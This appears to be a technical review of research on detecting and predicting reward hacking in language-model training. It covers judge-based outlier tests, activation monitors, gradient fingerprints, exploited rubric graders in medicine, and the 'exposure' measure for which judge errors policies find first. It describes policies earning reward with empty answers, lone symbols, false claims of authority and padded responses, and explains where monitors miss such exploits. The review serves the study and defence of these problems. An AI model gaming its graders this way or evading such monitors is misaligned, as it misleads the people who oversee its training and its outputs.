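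| Model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 31.5 / 27.3 |
| Llama 3 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 50.2 / 11.2 | 32.0 / 26.0 | 31.7 / 24.8 |
| Mistral | 50.7 / 15.9 | 44.8 / 17.7 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 36.7 / 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 42.7 / 20.8 | 31.6 / 27.5 | 34.0 / 21.7 |

IBL won more often than it lost in all 16 comparisons. Its lead was large on the two datasets about helpfulness and much smaller on the two about harmlessness. According to the researchers, IBL did better because a KL penalty restrains the probability of every token, while a penalty on the hidden representation leaves the policy free to change its wording. They tuned the KL penalty by choosing its strength from eight candidates.

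A KL penalty still did well where hacking was most common. On both harmlessness datasets, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty beat those trained with InfoRM and no penalty. InfoRM without a penalty won on both datasets for Llama 2 and Mistral, so a more compact reward model made up for the lack of a penalty only for some models.

All of these results concern KL as a penalty. The detection experiments did not test KL as a measure of hacking; they compared Mahalanobis distance only with other distances in the hidden space. We therefore don't know whether D identifies hacked responses better than their log-ratios would, which matters more to an auditor than how well KL works as a penalty.

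### How far the test can be trusted

The 1% threshold is accurate only if the starting model's representations are approximately normally distributed. InfoRM's training pushes each response's coordinates towards standard normal noise, but this doesn't guarantee that the means for different responses are normally distributed. Miao and colleagues filter out starting-model responses that fall outside a high-probability ellipsoid around the mean. If the true distribution has long tails, this filter discards unusual but legitimate responses, and similar responses from the trained policy may then look like outliers.

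Before the test, InfoRM also applies a mapping that preserves local structure, to make hacked responses stand out more. The mapping may improve detection, but it makes the chi-squared calculation harder to justify, because the transformed representations may not be normally distributed.

Even when the data are normally distributed, the test needs a large reference sample. Estimating a covariance matrix in 128 dimensions from 1,000 responses makes new responses look farther away than they are. About 14% of new responses from the starting model would exceed the 1% threshold, compared with 1.4% if the reference sample had 10,000 responses. Instead of relying on the formula, an auditor can set aside some of the starting model's responses and choose a threshold that flags 1% of them.

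#### Labels from GPT-4

Miao and colleagues cite earlier work to say that GPT-4's labels align closely with human standards, but they give no agreement rate. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so an error in its preferences could affect both the labels and the measure of quality. A second judge, or a few hundred human labels, would have strengthened the evidence.

The three signs in GPT-4's instructions also make the task easier. Endless repetition, needless refusal and going off topic are all unusual for a competent starting model, so an outlier test has a good chance of finding them. Flattery or a confident falsehood would show none of the three signs if the reply stayed on topic. GPT-4 would label such responses as normal, and the experiment would count the test as correct if it did not flag them. The instructions also don't tell GPT-4 to judge whether the reward model overrated the response.

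#### Using the judge to inspect itself

In some experiments, the researchers trained the policy against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only to examine the policy's responses. This made the test partly independent of the judge that the policy had exploited. But the two reward models had learned from the same preference data and started from the same kind of language model, so they probably shared some errors.

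When InfoRM is also the judge, its score and the distance used in the outlier test come from the same representation. If a flattering reply and a good explanation have nearly the same representation, the flattering reply will get a high score and a small distance. The bottleneck could make this more likely, because it discards any difference between the two that didn't help predict the training labels. The test can only find exploits that the encoder still represents as unusual.

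MOP is also harder to interpret after training with IBL, which rewards the policy for keeping D small. A low MOP then partly reflects the penalty, just as a low KL does after training with a KL penalty. GPT-4's labels and win rates are better evidence because the policy was not trained on them, and both improved with IBL.

#### Good responses that are new

A test for unusual responses may also flag good ones. If the score is a linear function of the representation, a response that scores four standard deviations above the starting model's average must have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 4, whether or not it deserves the score. If the representation has two coordinates, the test would flag that response.

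With 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 for the starting model, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A typical response would cross the threshold only if its score rose by about 6.3 standard deviations, or if every coordinate moved by 0.56 standard deviations in an uncorrelated space. The second kind of change could be a broad, harmless result of training, yet it would push about half of the policy's responses over the threshold.

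The experiments offer some reassurance, because responses that GPT-4 did not label as hacked stayed near the starting model's cluster. Many of these were presumably better than the starting model's own responses, but they came from policies trained in the same few ways. A harder test would include excellent responses from experts or a much stronger model, which could be better than the starting model's and also very different from them.

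Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for interpreting D as a measure of how wrong the judge could be about a response. It again assumes that the score is linear, and that the preference data determine its coefficients only to within an ellipsoid of plausible values. The lowest plausible score for a response is then its estimated score minus a constant times D. A large D is therefore a reason to check a response, but it doesn't prove that the score is too high. The argument also assumes that the preference data came from the starting model. In the experiments they came from existing datasets, so distance from the starting model measures the judge's uncertainty less directly.

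#### Ordinary reward models

Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden space were more scattered than in InfoRM's and did not reliably correspond to responses labelled as hacked. Miao and colleagues conclude that MOP and IBL apply only to InfoRM.

The evidence for this is a plot made with t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data on a page. t-SNE preserves which points are close neighbours but distorts larger distances, so the plot cannot show whether some distance measure in the original space would have worked. Still, a developer with an ordinary reward model has no good reason to assume the test will work on it, and would need to train an InfoRM and repeat the validation.

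### Monitoring the policy's activations

Other methods examine the policy's internal computations instead of the judge's. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the same language model, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, the set of short tasks with exploitable metrics. The benign version is the reference, but the method also needs the hacking version as an example of what to look for.

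The monitor records activations, the intermediate values inside the network, at every token in the model's last four layers. A sparse autoencoder, itself a network, rewrites these activations as combinations of a few features, which are easier to classify. A linear classifier then estimates the probability that they came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

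Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The monitor had not been trained on data from any of these versions. Its average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples. They compared its classifications with GPT-4o's labels using F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacked with the share of hacked responses that the monitor flags. F1 was 0.87 to 0.91 for Falcon, 0.76 to 0.95 for Llama and 0.86 to 0.90 for Qwen.

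These scores are hard to interpret without the rate of hacking. If 80% of a model's responses are hacked, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.89. The classifier's training labels also recorded only which version produced each activation, so it may have learned other differences between the two sets of fine-tuning data. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests it detects more than those differences. However, the hacking examples all came from one dataset, and none of the tests involved a policy that had discovered its own exploit of a learned judge.

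The monitor can flag hacking before a response is complete, but the best time to check depends on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability of hacking was highest early in Llama's reasoning and rose towards the end of Qwen's. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen.

### Gradient fingerprints

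Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use no reference model in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. For each response, they calculate a gradient, the direction in which the policy's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. They do this for small sets of weights added to the five layers where the hidden representation changes most, then compress the result into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers.

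A clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints from one checkpoint into two groups. A strong language model, used in place of an expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group looks more like hacking. The score for any other response depends on whether its fingerprint is closer to that group's centre or to the other's.

The tests used maths, coding and logic problems that were checked automatically rather than by a learned judge. In the maths and coding prompts, Wang and colleagues hid a hint that gave away the answer, such as a problem number that was also the solution. They counted a response as hacked if the model succeeded with the correct hint but failed when the hint was wrong. This test is more reliable than another model's opinion of the text, though GPT-5 supplied the labels for the logic problems.

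F1 was about 80% for logic and code. A method that cut the model's reasoning short, to see how early it could already give the rewarded answer, reached about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning reached about 40% on logic and 10% on code. On maths, the researchers also compared fingerprints with simpler ways of representing a response:

| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Hidden representations | Text embeddings |
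|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each column uses clustering, and the hidden representations come from the same layers as the gradients. Gradients did better until step 20, when 92% of responses were hacked and all three methods failed. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it split the hacked responses between the two groups instead of isolating the few sound ones.

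Even when the method worked, each group contained a mix of hacking and sound responses. At step 10 on maths, 82% of responses in the sounder group passed the hint test, compared with 34% in the other. The language model that labelled the groups was also too lenient. At one coding checkpoint, it judged every example from the sounder group to be free of hacking, although only 59% of that group passed the hint test. It still ranked the two groups correctly, which is enough when both hacking and sound responses are present. But the algorithm always produces two groups, even from a checkpoint with no hacking, and whoever reads the few examples would then have to recognise that neither group should be flagged.

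## Training against rubric graders in medicine and science

The tests described so far treat a judge's score as a single number. Many recent judges instead grade answers against a checklist, called a rubric, so an auditor can count their mistakes item by item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracks reward hacking this way in four training runs at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The paper also proposes a measure of hacking that uses only the rubric and the policy's own log-probabilities, so it doesn't need a judge or the starting model.

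### Rewards from a checklist

A rubric lists criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model, the grader, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader credits it and 0 if not. A response that earns credit for criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 has a reward of 0.8.

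Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so language models write most of those used in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 rubric items per prompt from reference answers in medicine and science. The models also labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics with an average of about 30 criteria per medical prompt.

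*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Some of its 16 criteria check facts, such as the peak between ages 2 and 3. Others require a separate section on the upper age limit, at least two uses of each of two synonyms, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two criteria require a short, focused answer, but a policy can earn most of the reward by writing much more than the question needs.

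### Two graders and a panel

All four runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt (16 in this study) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The runs covered two subjects, medicine and science, and used two graders, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

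Using a weak grader saves developers money, since training requires a verdict on every response. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini for this, and said their stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each given the same grading instructions as the training grader. Before training, they compared both graders with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the starting model. During training, they identified the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit in a given window and measured the exploitation rate, which is the share of those criteria that all three panel members rejected.

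| Subject and grader | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak medical grader, the panel rejected about two in three of the criteria for which the smallest policy was newly earning credit. Larger policies exploited this grader too. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave their responses higher scores overall.

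The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend, because a noisy grader will wrongly credit some new criteria even if the policy has learned nothing about the grader's errors. However, the rate can rise without any increase in wrongly credited criteria. If the panel rejects 40 of 100 newly credited criteria early in training and 40 of 60 later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because the policy is making fewer real gains.

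Slower improvement seems to explain part of the rise, based on the panel's own scores. In the weak medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was 0.360 at step 450. In the weak science run, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. Both policies mostly stopped improving on the rubric but lost little of their earlier gains.

#### How good is the panel?

The accuracy of the exploitation rate depends on the accuracy of the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel on about 3,200 criteria each in medicine and science, which experts in those subjects had marked as met or not met. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous rejections scored just over 80. The strong grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5.

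On this test, the strong grader agreed with the experts as closely as the panel members did. The grader may therefore have been right about some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong runs. The weak grader trailed by only about four to six points, yet it was much easier to exploit. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary responses can evidently grow large when training rewards responses that exploit the grader's errors.

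The experts had labelled responses from GPT-4 models to different prompts, so the test does not show how reliable the panel is on responses from a policy that has learned to score well with a grader. If the policy also learns to mislead the panel, the measured exploitation rate will be too low.

#### An outside check on HealthBench

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both medical policies on 1,000 of them, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained against the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain. (The paper gives 25%, which does not match its table.) The policy trained against the strong grader peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

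Later experiments with the weak grader showed larger declines. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's science prompts and tested it on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. On the harder part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score for a policy trained on medical prompts peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%. Most of these results came from single runs, but a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

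#### What the graders get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader had wrongly credited each exploited criterion, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The grader often gave credit for a multi-part requirement when the response met only some of the parts. It also treated implied content as stated, and accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required point.

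*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* criticises the study for not explaining what causes such errors. A deletion test in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) does show that some verdicts depend little on the required content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general remarks and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini credited the criterion in 93.1% of cases, only 11 percentage points more.

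A newer grader, GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 69.8% of cases after the required content was removed. Some edits may have left traces of that content, which would make both graders look worse than they are. But a policy trained against either grader could still earn credit by writing general remarks and omitting the specifics.

### The self-internalization gap

Because a panel of frontier models is too expensive to run on every checkpoint of every project, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of hacking in the policy itself. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

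At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric C into the policy's instructions, along with a request to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and sample a response y to prompt x. They compute the log-probability of y with the rubric still in place. They then remove the rubric and compute the log-probability that the same policy gives to exactly the same text. The gap is the difference per token, averaged over prompts:

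Δ = average of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, C)] / (number of tokens in y)

Suppose a 200-token response has a log-probability of −100 with the rubric and −160 without it. Its gap is −60/200, or −0.30 nats per token. If a response from a later checkpoint has log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the gap has narrowed to −0.10. The policy has become more likely to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in front of it. (The order of subtraction here is the one that fits the study's results, in which a higher gap goes with higher quality.)

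#### A KL divergence within one policy

Leave out the division by length and reverse the sign, and the average becomes

average of log[π(y|x, C)/π(y|x)], with y drawn from π(·|x, C)

This is the definition of KL(π(·|x, C)‖π(·|x)), the divergence of the policy with the rubric from the policy without it. The gap is therefore the negative of a per-token estimate of this divergence. The researchers divide each response's total by its own length, so a token in a short response gets more weight than one in a long response, and the result differs slightly from the total KL divided by the average length.

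Both distributions come from the same checkpoint, so the gap between them does not measure drift from the starting model. An untrained policy has a large gap because it writes quite differently when it can see the rubric.

This avoids one problem with KL from the starting model, which counts harmless style changes. If training changes the policy's style equally with and without the rubric, both log-probabilities change by the same amount and the gap between them does not change.

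The gap can indicate quality only if responses written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standard they were. The starting model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. In the two weak runs, scores with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. A narrowing gap in these runs therefore meant that the policy's ordinary responses were improving, not that its responses with the rubric were getting worse.

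#### How closely it follows the panel

Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap stopped narrowing and then widened again under the weak graders, but kept narrowing until near the end under the strong ones.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because most of the change in the panel's reward comes from the rapid improvement at the start. Even the square root of the step number, which can only rise, has a correlation of 0.91 with the panel's reward at the ten checkpoints that the study tabulates for the weak medical run. A measure can therefore correlate highly with the panel's reward even if it never detects when improvement stops.

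The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but there are few peaks to compare. In both strong runs, the gap and the panel's reward peaked near the final checkpoint, so these runs hardly test whether the gap can detect a decline. In the weak medical runs, the two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400, the run's last checkpoint, so the gap indicated a decline that did not appear in the panel's reward.

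Stopping where the gap peaked would have given up at most 0.13% of panel reward in any of these three runs, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. Both losses were small, so the runs were an easy test. The panel's reward was nearly flat after its peak, and in the 7-billion-parameter run it was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350.

Each configuration was trained only once because of the cost, so the results don't show how much the peaks would move with a different random seed. The study's confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts.

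Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether longer answers alone explain the gap. Responses grew to 4.1 times their original length in the weak medical run and 2.8 times in the strong one. If length were closing the gap, the gap should have closed more in the weak run, but it stalled there.

#### The missing comparison with drift

The study's appendices list a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 but do not report the measured KL from the starting model, so we cannot tell whether KL would have located the peaks as well as the gap did. KL usually keeps growing during training, so it seems unlikely to have changed direction at the peaks, but a KL threshold fitted to an earlier run might have located them.

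The penalty itself did not prevent exploitation of the weak grader, and other studies report similar results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) varied the penalty coefficient in rubric-based training and scored the responses for coverage and appropriateness. At 0.01 or below, coverage fell and appropriateness did not improve. At 0.04, the policy appears to have learned little. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar hacking at every coefficient from 0 to 0.1 when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first.

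### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader would guarantee only that a policy satisfies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether satisfying the rubric makes the answers better, using the final policy from the strong medical run. The three panel models compared its responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not.

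The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. They were also longer, up from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Each of the three judges preferred the starting model.

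The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted almost 13,000 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they cannot list every way an answer might be wrong or padded.

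The extra errors seem to come mainly from the policy writing longer responses with more claims. When a prompt's responses met more of the criteria that ask for content, they also tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The researchers point out that these correlations do not prove that the rubrics caused the decline.

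The same trained model lost 0.24 points in overall quality on HealthBench, where criteria that penalise faults carry 22.5% of the weight, compared with 1.02 points on the RubricHub prompts. This fits the explanation, although the two sets of prompts differ in other ways.

The rubric-free judges' preference for the starting model may be partly due to their instructions. They were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is reasonable guidance for judging medical answers, but it describes the same fault that the trained model had developed. The experts' labels can't resolve this question because they cover single criteria, not overall preferences. The large fall in conciseness is easier to trust, since the answers had nearly tripled in length.

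A stronger grader still reduced the loss in overall quality. In a comparison of all four runs, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. But even the science policy trained with the strong grader, the best of the four on this measure, won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

#### Why the gap misses this kind of hacking

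In the strong medical run, the self-internalization gap kept narrowing while the answers got worse by the rubric-free standard. The gap could not have revealed this decline because it only measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes with the rubric in view. If the rubric encourages long answers full of doubtful claims, the gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

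Suppose the policy makes an unnecessary false claim in 50% of responses when it can see the rubric, and in 5% when it cannot. This difference contributes at least 0.83 nats, the KL divergence between the two rates, to the divergence between the two conditions. If training raises the rate without the rubric to 50%, that contribution can fall to zero, so the gap shrinks even though false claims have become ten times as common in that condition. If training instead raises a fault from 5% to 50% in both conditions, the gap need not change at all. Changes shared by both conditions can cancel out, so the gap can exclude harmful changes that the rubric does not mention along with harmless changes of style.

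KL divergence from the starting model would detect both changes but could not show that they were harmful. It would be at least 0.83 nats if the starting model also had the fault in 5% of its ordinary responses. A more direct check would be to have judges without the rubric rate the responses that the policy writes when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues validated that target with the rubric-based panel, which misses the same problems as the gap.

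## Predicting which judge error a policy will find from its starting model

The comparisons so far examine a policy during or after training. The starting model can also be informative before training begins, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce an exploit that the policy sometimes writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used this to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first.

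### Judges that accept empty answers

Judges that compare a response with a reference answer sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark, a phrase that introduces a solution and then stops, or a bare claim to be correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. On average, GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. Yet Qwen's verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with those of human experts.

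Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen's rate of false acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning. They also added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter judge. This worked on all five sets, and the judge accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time.

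Testing a judge with bad answers shows which ones it accepts, but not which ones a policy will learn to write. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a small judge of maths answers more accurate by fine-tuning it, but after about 450 training iterations a policy learned to exploit it with single symbols and gibberish. A policy trained against the original judge did not learn to do this, although that judge had accepted lone symbols in 23.6% of tests and gibberish in 20.8%. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit those errors.

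### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, which they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the starting policy writes a pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

The second factor is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern, which is how often it marks incorrect responses containing the pattern as correct. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 responses per step and reported exposure as this expected number.

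With invented numbers, three patterns might compare as follows.

| Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbol | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Bare claim to be correct | 3% | 40% | 3.1 |
| Unfinished introduction | 5% | 10% | 1.3 |

The bare claim should spread first. It receives more than twice as many rewards as either the lone symbol, which is the judge's worst error, or the unfinished introduction, which is the policy's most common bad response.

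Wrongly accepted responses that are common early in training also tend to become more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training against a fixed judge that never rejects a correct answer. It shows that the pressure towards wrongly accepted responses includes a term proportional to their current share of all accepted responses. Growth is not inevitable, because a separate term can oppose it if the changes that make correct answers more likely also make wrongly accepted ones less likely.

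### The seeding experiment

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its task was to solve maths problems with whole-number answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, too few for exploitation to be likely in a short training run.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They split the patterns into three groups and made three starting policies, rotating the rates so that each group had a different rate in each policy (a Latin square). The same judge could then be tested on the same pattern at three rates, which separates the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's errors.

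Before training, the study estimated how often each starting policy wrote each pattern, using 4,000 sampled responses, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems. The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Three of these runs were controls without planted patterns. Every 10 steps, the policy wrote 200 test responses. An exploit counted as begun when the share of responses that had one pattern and were wrong but accepted was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start of training in two consecutive tests.

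### What exposure predicted

Exploitation began in 12 of the 33 seeded runs. The table shows how often each score was highest for the pattern the policy exploited first. The AUROC figures cover 24 of the runs and show how well each score separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones.

| Score | First exploit identified | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
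| Policy's rate of writing the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false positive rate does nearly as well as exposure on AUROC, presumably because it is enough to rule out the many patterns that a judge almost never accepts. One of the seven judges accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. Exposure helps most in choosing among the patterns a judge does accept. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploit was neither the judge's worst error nor the policy's most common pattern.

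The 12 runs are not fully independent because they used only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more starting policies, each with two planted patterns that together filled 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and they recorded their own predictions before training. All six were correct. In one run, the starting policy wrote a false claim of authority in 2.2% of responses and an empty "explanation" in 0.4%. The judge accepted the explanation more often (90% against 61%), but the policy exploited the claim first, at step 50.

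Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin: with twice the exposure, it began in about half the time. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of that value.

The judges that Huang and colleagues had compared behaved much as before. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original judge in one. Both judges were tested with the same starting policies, so the difference must come from the judges' errors. The fine-tuned judge accepted the two most relevant patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The fine-tuned judge was also more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the judge that was easier to exploit.

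#### Blocking a known exploit

Developers who discover an exploit may block it. Lyu and colleagues tested this case in four runs by automatically rejecting one pattern. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the runs, while the false positive rate was wrong in all four. Exposure's failed prediction involved a pattern that offered the policy little gain, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses in general.

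In two of these runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited first in the original run. Blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the policy switched to another pattern.

#### Later exploits

Exposure does not predict which exploit will eventually dominate. In the run with the claim of authority, the empty explanation began to spread 20 steps later and had replaced the claim by step 300. In two other two-pattern runs, the later exploit also replaced the earlier one. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. The exploit that the judge accepts most often may therefore dominate eventually, provided the policy still writes it occasionally.

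### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight. Some patterns stayed rare on easy problems even with exposures of up to 9.4 rewards per step.

GRPO's way of scaling rewards offers an explanation. After subtracting a group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets a boost of

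√[7(1 − q)/(8q)]

Each accepted response gets a boost of 2.5 when the judge accepts one response in eight, but 0.54 when it accepts six in eight. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit got a boost about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

Rejected attempts also affect what training reinforces. In the invented example, the judge accepts the bare claim 40% of the time. That is more often than ordinary attempts succeed on hard problems (about 20%) but less often than they succeed on easy ones (more than 60%), where training would discourage the claim. Accounting for this in the score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by correctly ranking the patterns that stayed rare on easy problems. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty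 may not fully explain the difference between them.

### What this implies for KL

If the starting policy writes a pattern in a fraction p of its responses, the minimum KL divergence from that policy at which the pattern can appear in every response is log(1/p), or 3.5 nats when p is 3%. Every exploit in the 12 runs had an exposure of at least 1.92 rewards per step, so the starting policy must have written it in at least 0.75% of responses. The minimum KL divergence for any of these exploits to appear in every response was therefore at most 4.9 nats.

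If K stands for this minimum cost, the number of rewards per step is

256 × (judge's false positive rate) × e^(−K)

Among errors that a judge accepts equally often, the policy should therefore first find the one that requires the least KL. This is a problem for detectors that rely on KL, because the exploits most likely to appear are also among those that raise it least. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy reached 10 nats while improving, so an alarm set to allow that much drift could miss a complete takeover by an exploit. The exploit that requires the least KL does not always appear first, however. In two of the two-pattern runs, the first exploit required 0.2 to 0.3 nats more than the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

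All of this is an inference from the bound. Lyu and colleagues reported no KL measurements, and the policies may have changed in other ways that raised the total KL divergence. The inference applies best to exploits that the starting model already writes fairly often. The original policy wrote all 14 patterns together about once in 9,200 responses, so using any one of them in every response would have required a KL divergence of at least 9.1 nats.

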